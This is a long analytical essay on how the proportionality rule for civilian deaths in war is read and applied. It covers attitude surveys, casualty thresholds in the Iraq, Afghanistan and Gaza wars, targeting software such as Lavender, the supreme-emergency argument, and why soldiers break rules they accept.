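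Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers who commit war crimes* (2019) reports that 62.8% of respondents said the soldiers who attacked the base had acted ethically when Eastland was defending itself, against 22% when Eastland was the aggressor. If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 150 people and a margin of error of about eight points, so a gap of 41 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. For soldiers who volunteered to fight for the aggressor, 56.9% favoured prison and 40.6% favoured execution just for taking part. When the scenario included the massacre, these figures rose to 73.1% and 49.6%.

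A just cause also made people more lenient about the massacre. Sagan and Valentino found that 43% wanted no punishment for soldiers on the defending side, compared with 18.5% for those on the aggressor's side. McMahan would reject this leniency, since a just cause doesn't make it permissible to murder civilians. The researchers conclude that writing a view like his into the laws of war would reinforce dangerous intuitions.

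In *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* (2019), McMahan points out that the survey's phrase "acted ethically" does not distinguish between soldiers who did nothing wrong and soldiers who did wrong but had an excuse. Some respondents did seem to accept excuses, since only 21.8% would execute the unwilling conscripts, about half the figure for volunteers. He also reads the question about punishment as covering everyone who attacked the base, many of whom would have had no part in the massacre. If respondents read it that way too, some of the 43% may have wanted to punish the killers but not their whole army.

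Many answers were also strange. About one respondent in eight called the unprovoked invasion justified, and in a follow-up survey almost three quarters agreed that ethics don't apply in war. McMahan concludes that many of these people are deeply confused, which seems right. Another answer is harder to dismiss. When Eastland was the aggressor, more than two thirds denied that its soldiers were justified in killing Westrian troops who would otherwise have killed them. The question doesn't use the word "ethically", and it bears directly on the case of the robber and the guard.

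People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Walzer, in *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019), calls Sagan and Valentino's findings disturbing but suspects that people would answer differently if asked to think about how they would want the other side to treat them. In experiments described in Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality*, more than half of the American participants endorsed equal treatment when the researchers explained it in the abstract. *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), another reply to Sagan and Valentino, calls for replication before anyone draws broad conclusions.

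The dispute may also have affected the results of the proportionality experiment. Its participants judged attacks by country A, which country B had invaded. Participants who think a just cause gives a side more latitude, as many of Sagan and Valentino's respondents apparently did, would have set a higher limit for A than for B, while those who apply the law would have set the same limit for both. Since nobody judged an attack by B, the experiment can't show how much of the spread comes from this disagreement.

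### Whether children count for more

Kasher and Yadlin rank civilians by which state is responsible for them. Another dispute is about age. Provost and Wijenayake imagine a drone crew that has found the leader of an armed group in an isolated house with six children under ten, who are there for a birthday party. They ask whether the expected harm is greater than it would be with six adults.

Most experts read the treaty rule as giving every civilian life the same weight. Provost and Wijenayake argue that the rest of the law supports giving children more. The Geneva Conventions and the 1977 treaty give children special protection, for instance through safety zones and evacuation from besieged areas. The law also treats some civilian objects as more valuable than others. When the Yugoslavia tribunal considered the destruction of the Old Bridge of Mostar, it took the bridge's great symbolic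 value into account. If a historic bridge can count for more than an ordinary one, they argue, then a child can count for more than an adult. They also argue on moral grounds that children depend on adults, are blameless, and tend to suffer more severe injuries from blasts.

Some experts reply that giving lives different weights is a slippery slope. If children count for more because they are blameless, an attacker might claim that a prison full of convicts counts for less than a kindergarten. Provost and Wijenayake answer that extra protection for some civilians does not reduce the protection of others and only requires commanders to reconsider more attacks.

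This answer works if the alternative to an attack is not attacking, but it fails if the commander is choosing between attacks. Suppose she can hit a target at noon, when she expects to kill two children, or at midnight, when she expects to kill three adults. If each child counts as much as two adults, the noon attack counts as four adult deaths and the midnight attack as three, so she attacks at midnight and three adults die to save two children. That may be the right choice, but giving children extra protection has left the adults with less protection.

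People who accept a higher weight must still decide how much higher. Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli army, complained that the law doesn't specify whether one child equals one adult or five. For the birthday party, *H* would be 6 if a child counts as one adult and 30 if a child counts as five.

They must also agree on who is a child. The law uses both 15 and 18 as age limits, but a drone crew can only judge by appearance. In February 2010, a US crew was watching three pickup trucks in the Afghan province of Uruzgan when the analysts screening the video reported one or two children. When asked whether they meant toddlers or teenagers, the analysts changed this to "adolescents". One analyst took an adolescent to be a non-hostile person aged 9 to 14. Another put the range at 7 to 13 and thought such people were dangerous in a war. American helicopters then killed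 between 16 and 23 people, and the wounded included children aged 5, 12 and 14. A military investigation found that everyone in the trucks was a civilian.

The claim that soldiers already give children extra weight rests partly on ten interviews with current or former members of the Canadian, Indian, Israeli, Dutch and Sri Lankan forces. None of them seemed indifferent to the presence of children, which fits the "instinctive bias" in Gisel's report, but their practice varied. An Israeli military lawyer described a basic rule against killing children in targeted killings, though Provost and Wijenayake note that the war in Gaza since October 2023 has changed such assessments. An Indian officer said that nobody can look out for children while bullets are flying. Members of the American, British, French and Australian forces were generally reluctant to discuss the issue, so the interviews leave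 out several of the forces that carry out the most airstrikes.

A commander may spare children without believing that their lives are worth more. Provost and Wijenayake also report that commanders fear the anger that children's deaths cause among local people and abroad. A commander who acts on that fear lowers her estimate of *A*, because the strike would lose her army support, and may give children no extra weight in *H*. She would decide the birthday party case in the same way as a colleague who thinks that children matter more, but the two would disagree about a strike that nobody would ever hear about.

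### A company, a division and a government

People also read the principle differently because they hold different positions. The division commander outside the town works at what armies call the operational level. Bohrer and Osiel also give examples from the levels below and above. At the tactical level, a company knows that the enemy is holding one of its soldiers in a house with an elderly couple who can't leave. A rescue would probably kill the couple in the crossfire. At the strategic level, a government has endured months of ambushes and roadside bombs along its border. To deter further attacks, it plans a large campaign that will probably cause civilians more harm than the enemy has caused the state and its troops.

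People at different levels of command judge the advantage of an attack against different goals. The company wants to rescue one soldier. The division commander wants to take a town and has to consider how many soldiers she will have left for the next one. The government wants the attacks on the border to stop, which may depend on a hundred strikes and on how the enemy's leaders react. If the same house appeared in all three plans, a captain might see no advantage in destroying it beyond killing the four men inside, while a minister might think it would help deter the enemy for years. The treaty's phrase "concrete and direct" should rule out very remote benefits, but Australia and other states assess an attack as a whole, which leaves room for argument about which benefits are too remote to count.

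The two levels also fall under different rules. International law has one proportionality requirement for going to war and another for conduct during the war. The first concerns how much force a state needs to defend itself, and the second is the treaty rule discussed so far. Bohrer and Osiel argue that the dispute over force protection persists because people confuse these two requirements, and because the treaty rule works differently for a division and a company. In their view, the positions of Kasher and Yadlin, Margalit and Walzer, and Luban are each the most accurate at one level and less accurate at the other two.

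This helps to explain how a leader and a combatant can reach opposite verdicts without disagreeing about the value of a life, but it is less convincing as a solution to the dispute. Kasher and Yadlin meant their ranking for everyone from the head of government to the individual soldier. Their reason was that the soldier is a citizen to whom the state owes protection, and this does not obviously weaken further down the chain of command. The elderly couple's deaths would also be the same loss whether a captain or a minister decided on the rescue.

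Seniority doesn't always make people more permissive. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, warned in a directive that civilian deaths could turn tactical victories into strategic defeats by alienating the population. For a commander in his position, a farmer's death was a military loss as well as a moral one. A platoon under machine-gun fire from the farmer's compound would find the immediate threat much easier to see than the damage to the wider campaign.

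Political leaders also have to consider public opinion at home. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) write in *Inconstant Care* that prevailing theories suggest deaths among a country's soldiers and among foreign civilians both reduce support for a war in Western democracies. A prime minister may therefore prefer bombing because soldiers' deaths would end the campaign, or forbid it because pictures of dead civilians would. Either concern could decide her view of the town, though public support at home is hardly the concrete and direct advantage that the treaty refers to.

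Bohrer and Osiel support their argument with legal analysis and examples from recent wars. Measuring the effect of position would require describing the same attack to lieutenants, generals and ministers and comparing their answers. Position probably explains little of the variation in answers in the 2019 experiment, because everyone judged the same attacks from the same imaginary distance.

### Nationality and exposure to war

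That experiment did find a large difference between American and Israeli officers. In their closing remarks in the Hebrew report, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman note that both armies teach the same requirement. They attribute the difference to national or organisational culture. Another possible influence is whether people have lived through a war at home.

The ICRC's *People on War* survey of 2016 gives some indication of this. It polled over 17,000 people in 16 countries, including countries at war and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). In the countries at war, 78% said it was wrong to attack enemy fighters in populated areas knowing that many civilians would be killed, compared with 50% in the five permanent members.

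Exposure to war is the obvious explanation, since people who have been shelled know what shelling does. But the groups are also likely to imagine different sides of the attack. Someone in Yemen may picture her own street, while someone in France may picture a French pilot. By Kremnitzer's test, the French respondent should picture her own street too. The survey can't separate the effects of exposure and imagination from those of other differences between the countries. The question also didn't describe a particular target, so a person who answered "wrong" might still accept a strike on an enemy headquarters that would kill two bystanders.

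The survey polled the public, not combatants, so it does not show that soldiers from countries at war would set lower limits. Fighting in a war is not the same as living under bombardment, and combat experience made no notable difference among the officers in the 2019 experiment.

More recent experiments with Israelis and Americans come closer to separating these influences. According to PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026), the researchers varied the countries in the story and the participant's role in it. Israelis read about real adversaries, such as the Palestinians or Iran, or about Egypt, a strategic partner. Americans read about North Korea or Iraq, and some versions used invented countries. Participants imagined themselves as either citizens of the attacking state or neutral observers, so the researchers could distinguish loyalty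 to one's own side from general views about civilian deaths. As the title indicates, political ideology influenced how many deaths people found acceptable. It also strongly affected the Israeli lawyers who judged the targeted killing in 2016, so a difference between two countries' averages may partly reflect how many hawks and doves each sample contains.

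## How do leaders change the limits from one war to the next?

Leaders can use rules of engagement to change how many civilians an army is prepared to kill, without changing the law or any officer's moral views. The casualty threshold is the easiest part of those rules to compare between wars. It is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack is forbidden or needs more senior approval. The American threshold was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets in the later war against the Islamic State group. The Israeli army set its threshold at 20 in Gaza in October 2023. Both countries say they follow the rule of proportionality, and its wording did not change in those twenty years.

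### From an estimate to a signature

Before an attack, an analyst estimates how many civilians it would kill, and the officer in charge compares the estimate with the threshold in his orders. He may decide for himself unless the estimate is above the threshold, in which case he has to ask whichever rank the orders name. The strike on the brigade headquarters is expected to kill twelve civilians, so an officer with a threshold of 20 could order it himself, but one with a threshold of 10 would have to ask a general.

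The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01* (2009), an instruction from the most senior American officers, describes how analysts make the estimate in up to five levels of assessment, normally counting casualties only at the last. At the first level, they draw a zone around the target, wide enough for the effects of almost any conventional weapon. If the zone contains civilians or their buildings, they consider guided bombs, then particular warheads and fuzes, then burying the bomb before it explodes or steering its approach away from houses. At the first three levels, the risk is acceptable if a person standing in the open in summer clothes would have less than a 10% chance of serious or fatal wounds. If no option lowers the risk enough, they estimate how many people will be hurt or killed. If civilians also use the target building, they count everyone inside as a civilian.

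The method leaves out malfunctioning weapons, passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody could predict. According to the instruction, most incidents of civilian harm result from misidentified targets. An analyst who mistakes a family for fighters will not count them as civilians, so even the lowest threshold will not protect them.

The president or the secretary of defense sets the thresholds for each operation. A single number doesn't reflect military advantage. If the threshold were 30 expected deaths, a junior commander could approve a strike expected to kill 29 people to destroy a minor depot, while a strike on the enemy's high command expected to kill 31 would go to Washington. The threshold determines who judges proportionality. A commander deciding on a strike below it still has to make that judgement, although he may be tempted to think that someone has already made it for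 him.

### Thirty in Iraq

Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) quotes Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's high-value targeting at the start of the Iraq war: "The magic number was 30." If planners expected a strike to kill 30 civilians, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush had to approve it personally. Neither had to be told about strikes expected to kill fewer.

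According to Garlasco, about 300 targets were over the threshold at first. Planners changed the bombs' size, angle and fuzes until only about 25 were still over it, and Washington approved all of those except two buildings that housed foreign journalists. A senior official gave Human Rights Watch a similar count of 24 to 28 targets, of which American forces hit 20. But a news report copied to the mailing list of CASI, a group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, says that more than 50 strikes were proposed and Rumsfeld approved them all. The higher figure may include strikes that commanders proposed after the war began.

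By any of these counts, Washington refused almost no strikes. The threshold still had an effect, because planners had changed about 275 strikes to get under it. But a planner who reduced a strike's estimated deaths from 45 to 29 no longer had to call Washington for approval, and nobody has published how far below 30 the revised estimates were.

The system worked worst when planners were in a hurry. American aircraft carried out fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders and killed none of the leaders, but four of the strikes killed 42 civilians. Human Rights Watch found that Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, had not made adequate estimates for all of these attacks. It often located targets by tracking satellite phones, which was accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could be anywhere in an area of 31,400 square metres.

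The failures should also have changed the estimate of military advantage. If each strike independently had a one-in-ten chance of killing its target, the probability of fifty failures in a row would have been about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). So the expected advantage of another strike was probably well under a tenth of the value of killing a leader. Human Rights Watch blames poor reviews of completed strikes for the failure to stop earlier.

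### Two sets of rules in Afghanistan

By 2007, a NATO mission and a separate American counterterrorism force were fighting in Afghanistan under different limits. Both relied almost entirely on American aircraft directed from the same air command centre in Qatar. NATO would not carry out a planned strike if it had any reason to think that even one civilian might be in the compound. Its spokesman, Major John Thomas, confirmed to Salon that the American force's standards were looser, so the risk to civilians depended partly on which force was planning the strike. He explained that NATO's job was not counterterrorism and depended on the goodwill of Afghans.

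Planned strikes were a minority, however. Most civilian deaths occurred when troops under fire called for air support, according to Colonel Gary Crowder, the centre's deputy director. Nobody had time to make a formal estimate then, so a threshold could not be applied.

General McChrystal's tactical directive of July 2009 addressed these cases, but the parts he made public set no numerical limit. He told commanders to limit air strikes on homes and other places likely to contain civilians, and to weigh the gain from each strike against the Afghan support it would lose. He allowed such strikes only under conditions that he kept secret. Troops could still use air strikes to defend themselves if they had no other option. When his successor, David Petraeus, revised the directive in August 2010, he forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval, which suggests that some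 had read McChrystal's order more strictly than he wrote it.

Civilian deaths that the United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed to Afghan government and international forces fell from 828 in 2008 to 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, even though the fighting grew. The coalition's own deaths rose from about 300 in 2008 to about 700 in 2010, but its troop numbers roughly doubled, and roadside bombs, which air strikes on houses do little to stop, caused more than half of the deaths. These totals therefore don't show whether the directive led to more or fewer deaths among soldiers.

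There is some evidence that avoiding harm to civilians may reduce later attacks on troops. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Luke Condra, Joseph Felter and colleagues found that insurgent attacks in Afghanistan increased in districts where international forces had recently killed or injured civilians. If this is right, a platoon that held back might have spared another platoon an ambush weeks later, but its own soldiers still took the immediate risk.

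### From zero to no number at all

By Peter Gersten's account, American thresholds began as a way to let more strikes go ahead. Gersten, a retired air force officer who helped direct the campaign against the Islamic State group, told Defense Daily that a drone crew was watching the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar on 7 October 2001. A military lawyer stopped the attack because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards, and Omar drove away. Central Command then decided to agree on numbers in advance. With a limit of six, a commander who saw four unidentified people could attack, and the lawyer would have to stand down.

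The limits later became much stricter. In the war against the Islamic State group, the threshold was zero for most targets until the end of 2016, although it could vary with the target's importance. Civilians still died, and BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, that broke the limit. Senior officers were also willing to go higher. Gersten recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a threshold of 15. He says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100", but officers presumably didn't ask about strikes they expected him to reject.

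David Deptula, a retired general, argues that a limit of zero backfires because it prolongs the war and gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, sees strong evidence that lower limits reduce civilian harm. They could both be right, since Woods is talking about deaths from air strikes, while Deptula also counts the people the Islamic State group would kill in the extra months. Neither gives Defense Daily figures that would allow a comparison.

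The Pentagon dropped these thresholds from its doctrine in 2018 and called them neither effective nor useful. It had rarely compared its estimates of civilian deaths with the actual number, which was one reason to doubt the thresholds. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives in the building and killed more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there, so a lower threshold might not have saved them. These problems call for better estimates rather than for abolishing the thresholds. Without a threshold, an officer still weighs the same unreliable estimate against the military advantage, but no rule requires him to ask anyone else.

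Austin, by then secretary of defense, approved a plan in 2022 that relied on specialist staff to help commanders prevent, investigate and learn from civilian harm. His successor, Pete Hegseth, has favoured looser limits. In February 2025 he dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force. That month CBS News reported that the administration had given commanders more freedom to approve strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields, and widened the range of people they could target. In September 2025 Hegseth told an audience of generals that American forces would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement".

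Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that cites *The Economist*, reports that by the time the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, Hegseth had cut the staff who assess civilian harm by 90%, and Central Command's team was at a third of its earlier strength. That day the two countries probably flew more attack missions than the roughly 1,300 that American forces flew at the start of each of their wars against Iraq, in 1991 and 2003. Cutting staff doesn't change any rule, but it leaves fewer people to tell a commander who is in a building and fewer to count the dead, so the effect on civilians will be hard to measure.

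### Twenty in Gaza

The best-documented change in a limit on civilian deaths came on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports a *New York Times* investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At one o'clock that afternoon, the Israeli army's leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five deaths, and only rarely ten or more.

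The order also added the lowest-ranking fighters to the list of targets, and officers could now bomb them at home among their families. Senior generals or political leaders had to approve any strike that risked more than 20 civilian deaths, and they occasionally accepted strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians to kill a Hamas commander.

Because a limit on each strike does not limit the total, on 8 October the high command set a second limit of 500 endangered civilians a day. This would have allowed 25 strikes a day that each endangered the maximum of 20 civilians. The high command removed the daily limit two days later.

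The estimates were often poor. In many cases, officers assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood, which they estimated from mobile phone use. On 16 November 2023, the air force hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If phone data suggested that 80% of the neighbourhood had left, the method would have given an estimate of about three people (16 × 0.2). But dozens of relatives had moved in, and 52 people were inside. Surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. An estimate of three would also have met the stricter limit of five, so the higher limit was not the only reason so many people died.

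The army later tightened its rules. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when they attacked low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat. By late January they needed it for nearly all such strikes, but mid-ranking officers could still authorize most strikes that endangered ten or fewer.

Gaza's health ministry counted more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months and more than 30,000 in the following year or so, so the monthly average fell from about 7,500 to about 2,400. But the air force's use of munitions fell even faster, from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 between February and May. These totals are therefore no evidence that the new rules made each bomb less deadly, but they are too crude to settle the question, because the ministry does not separate fighters from civilians and ground troops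 also killed people.

The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It called the conflict "unprecedented", citing the scale of the attack, the tunnels and the fighters hidden among civilians. It also said it had consistently used lawful means and methods.

### Software that proposes targets

Officers used up much of their list of vetted targets within days and turned to software to find more. One system, the Gospel, compared information from phone calls, satellite images and mobile phone signals. A common method was to flag a phone when it seemed to be near its owner's home address. Soldiers then listened to the calls to decide whether they had found a wanted man. Another system, Lavender, held the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. Three officers told Kingsley that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough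 to confirm someone as a militant.

The best-known figures come from an earlier investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024 and based on accounts from six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that a sample check had found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for everyone marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. They also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

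The Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It told *The New York Times* that officers always verified what automated systems produced, and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The disagreement is mostly about how people used the software. In both accounts, people ordered the attacks, so neither system was an autonomous weapon.

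If an army misidentifies a target, the strike is less proportionate than it calculated. A man who is not a militant belongs among the civilian dead with his family, and killing him brings no military advantage. The speed of finding targets also matters, because an army that allows 20 civilian deaths per strike puts far more civilians at risk if it finds 250 targets a day than if it finds ten.

### A new reading, a new estimate or a breach

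In the earlier notation, an officer will accept at most *kA*/*w* civilian deaths. When leaders raise or lower the limit, they may have changed their estimate of the advantage (*A*), their reading of "excessive" (*k*), or the weight they give to civilian lives (*w*). They may also have stopped applying the rule.

McChrystal mostly lowered the estimate of what bombing a farmhouse would gain, by warning that it could alienate Afghans. Someone who didn't care about Afghan lives could have accepted his reasoning.

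A senior Israeli officer explained the order of 7 October in a similar way, saying that the leadership believed the country faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. Killing a fighter may well be worth more when his side is attacking your towns. But the same order added lookouts and money changers to the targets, people the army had not thought worth bombing in earlier wars. If the permitted harm rises fourfold while the typical target becomes less important, a higher *A* is not a convincing explanation. Leaders seem more likely to have read "excessive" more leniently or given less weight to civilian lives, but we cannot tell which from the numbers.

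JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* reports that some Israeli officials went further and argued that the law permits higher civilian casualties when the state's survival is at stake. The article calls this a severe misapplication, because the rule applies to each attack and not to the war as a whole. The objection is sound, because if the advantage of the whole war counted toward every strike, hardly any strike would be excessive. Several states do assess an attack as a whole, but a strike on one man's flat contributes very little to national survival. An Israeli army spokesman made the same mistake in December 2023 when he called two dead civilians for every dead fighter a "tremendously positive" ratio, since an average of two is compatible with many strikes that killed twenty civilians for one fighter.

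Raising a threshold is not in itself a breach, since each officer must still refuse an attack she considers excessive. But a high threshold makes her less likely to ask whether an attack is excessive. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told *The New York Times* that mid-ranking officers might have understood the daily limit of 500 as a quota to reach.

### Supreme emergency

All these leaders claimed to be following the rule. Michael Walzer, who defends the moral equality of soldiers, also argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that leaders may on rare occasions openly break the rule. He calls this a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an exceptional kind, such as conquest by a regime that would enslave or exterminate whole peoples, rather than an ordinary defeat.

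His example is the British bombing of German cities. After the fall of France in 1940, Britain had few ways to hurt Germany except from the air. But an official study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it, so a city was about the smallest thing bombers could reliably hit. In February 1942 the government told the air force to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. This was an attack on civilians themselves, so it violated distinction, and no amount of military advantage would make it proportionate.

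Walzer thinks that bombing cities may have been justified while Britain stood alone and a Nazi victory seemed close. Leaders were then weighing a crime they were certain to commit against an immeasurable evil, though he holds that they were still guilty of the crime. The emergency had ended by the middle of 1942, with the Soviet Union and the United States in the war. Most of the several hundred thousand German civilians killed in the bombing died after that, and he thinks their deaths were unjustified. He thinks the same of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, because Japan in 1945 did not pose that kind of threat and the United States could have offered terms.

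The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already rejected any such exception in *Mr Truman's Degree* (1956), her protest against an honorary degree for President Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings. She held that killing innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. Her view would have required Britain to risk defeat, and Walzer's defenders think no one could ask that of a government responsible for millions of people whom the Nazis would have killed.

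Tony Coady makes a different objection in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004). If a state may kill civilians to prevent its destruction, he asks, why may a stateless people facing destruction not do the same? Walzer could reply that the exception rests on the survival of a community, whether or not it has a state. But many armed groups believe their people are about to be destroyed, and all of them could then claim the exception.

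The bombing is the best practical argument against the exception. Even if Walzer is right about 1940, British leaders kept bombing after the emergency ended, and they firebombed Dresden in February 1945. They had built the bombers, trained the crews and told the public that the raids were winning the war.

### Whether the public would object

Leaders of democracies might hold back if they expected voters to punish them for killing civilians. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), with a survey of Americans modeled on the choice the United States faced in 1945. In the survey's scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the American death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and after months of fighting the president must choose between marching on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more American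 soldiers, and dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

About 56% of respondents preferred to drop the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. When it would kill two million, about 48% preferred to drop it, and roughly 60% said they would approve if the president chose to. In another version, about two thirds preferred to kill 100,000 civilians with conventional bombs.

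This support goes far beyond what Walzer would allow. In the story, Iran did not threaten the survival of the United States, and civilians would die to save soldiers, five for each soldier in the first version and a hundred in the second. A president who made that choice could not claim a supreme emergency, but might well keep public support.

The survey gave people two options and did not ask them to consider whether either was lawful. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated and extended it in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that support for the bombing depended heavily on the survey's wording and on whether it raised law and ethics. They concluded that a majority would probably oppose the bombing in a realistic case. How far the public would let a leader go may therefore depend on whether anyone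 with a public voice, such as a general or a military lawyer, mentions the rule against targeting civilians before the bombing starts.

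## Why do combatants apply the principles weakly or ignore them?

The officers in the 2019 experiment set their limits in safety, with time to think. Soldiers in the field may be exhausted, frightened or grieving, and some do things that they themselves consider wrong. In 2006, an American military team added questions about ethics to its anonymous mental health survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. The roboticist Ronald Arkin later used the results to argue that robots could behave better than people.

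### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

The Mental Health Advisory Team IV survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41% of the soldiers and 44% of the Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that all noncombatants deserve to be treated with dignity and respect. Fewer than half would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants or unnecessarily damaged property.

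The last figure is probably too low for the soldiers. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives fuller counts from the same survey, in which 13% of soldiers had needlessly damaged or destroyed property, 6% had needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant, and 37% had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces.

Major General Gale Pollock, the acting army surgeon general, told reporters that the troops were not acting on their hostile thoughts and were not torturing anyone. The survey doesn't support either claim. Some of the troops had admitted to mistreating people, and the questions about conduct covered insults, property damage and blows, but not torture.

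Surveys like this record attitudes and admissions, not events. A soldier who kicked one man once counts the same as one who kicked someone every week, and the researchers did not survey Iraqis. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (US Army Office of the Surgeon General, 2008), which covers the next survey round, points out that attitudes predict behaviour only weakly. A Marine who thinks some noncombatants deserve no respect may still treat them correctly because his sergeant insists on it, and one who believes in treating everyone with respect may lash out after an ambush. The 53% of soldiers who did not agree with the statement about dignity include any who chose the middle of the five-point scale.

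The questions about property and blows are more useful here because they cover only acts that were "not necessary". A soldier who thought a beating was necessary would answer no. Those who answered yes were mostly admitting that they had fallen short of their own standard, so their answers are evidence of misconduct, not just of disagreement about the standard. But the published questions did not cover shooting a civilian or ordering an excessive strike, so they are little help in understanding how soldiers apply proportionality.

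Local leaders and medical staff chose the participants, mainly from combat units, rather than drawing a random sample, so the percentages do not represent the whole American force in Iraq.

The army surveyed another 2,279 soldiers in the autumn of 2007 and found little change. After adjustment for sex, rank and time deployed, the share who admitted damaging property needlessly went from 10.9% to 13.6%, and the share who admitted they had struck someone needlessly went from 5.3% to 6.1%. Neither change was statistically significant. The share who said that their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission fell from 10.0% to 7.4%. But the researchers compared five kinds of behaviour, and if the five were independent, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 11% of the time (1 − 0.976⁵).

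The lack of improvement is surprising, because soldiers in 2007 reported less combat than those in 2006 and were more satisfied with their ethics training. About 52% had come under attack or ambush, compared with 66% the year before.

In his master's thesis, *Where Are We?*, Ellis (2013) surveyed mid-career officers at the army's staff college, using questions modelled on the 2006 survey. He concluded that the average major behaved professionally and had absorbed the army's values, but needed a more demanding ethics education. He warned against comparing his results directly with those from Iraq. His participants had also just finished the college's ethics course, and they were much more senior than most of the soldiers in the earlier surveys.

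### How people who know a rule excuse themselves

Two years before the first survey of ethics in Iraq, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, in *The roots of behaviour in war*, tried to explain for the ICRC why fighters break rules that they accept. They drew on earlier research, on a survey of some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones, and on questionnaires given to about a hundred fighters in each of four countries: Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. Across these places, people agreed that war has limits and that fighters must not attack civilians, but they agreed much less about specific cases, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who are helping the enemy.

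Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard describe this as a gap between acknowledging a norm and applying it. Some of this gap may instead be disagreement about what the norm requires, such as which kinds of help count as taking a direct part in hostilities. By "applying" they mean what fighters said they intended to do; they did not observe anyone's conduct.

For example, suppose a roadside bomb near a village kills a popular sergeant. The next morning his platoon searches the village, and a soldier who would normally think it wrong to smash a family's furniture starts doing so.

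Obedience may be part of the reason, even though nobody ordered the damage. The lieutenant said at the briefing that the villagers must have known about the bomb, and he did not tell anyone to leave the villagers' belongings alone. The soldier accepts the lieutenant's description and worries less about acting rightly than about doing what the lieutenant expects. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard think violations result less often from criminal orders than from tacit permission or the lack of a clear order to obey the law.

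Conformity makes it harder for a soldier to stop taking part in destruction. Soldiers care a great deal about their comrades' respect, and one may feel disloyal if he stands aside while the others break things. Those who take part also feel less responsible because the whole group is doing it. Afterwards, people tend to explain such conduct as obedience and deny that they conformed.

The sergeant's death adds a motive for revenge. Fighters who have suffered violence or lost people close to them are more inclined in the short term to break the rules. One violation can also lead to others. If the villagers' sons retaliate for the search, the platoon will have another grievance.

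Dehumanisation weakens the soldier's reluctance to hurt the family. Leaders and journalists may have called the enemy vermin or a disease, and he may come to see anyone who lives nearby the same way. Physical distance can have a similar effect, because people find it easier to kill someone on a screen than someone at close range.

Moral disengagement lets a soldier mistreat civilians while still believing that this is wrong. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard take the idea from the psychologist Albert Bandura. People usually keep to their moral standards to avoid guilt, but they can also avoid it by redescribing what they are doing. A soldier who damages a family's furniture while searching their home can see himself as the real victim, or argue that the search will save lives and that the enemy does worse. He can also tell himself that it is only furniture, or that the family brought it on themselves.

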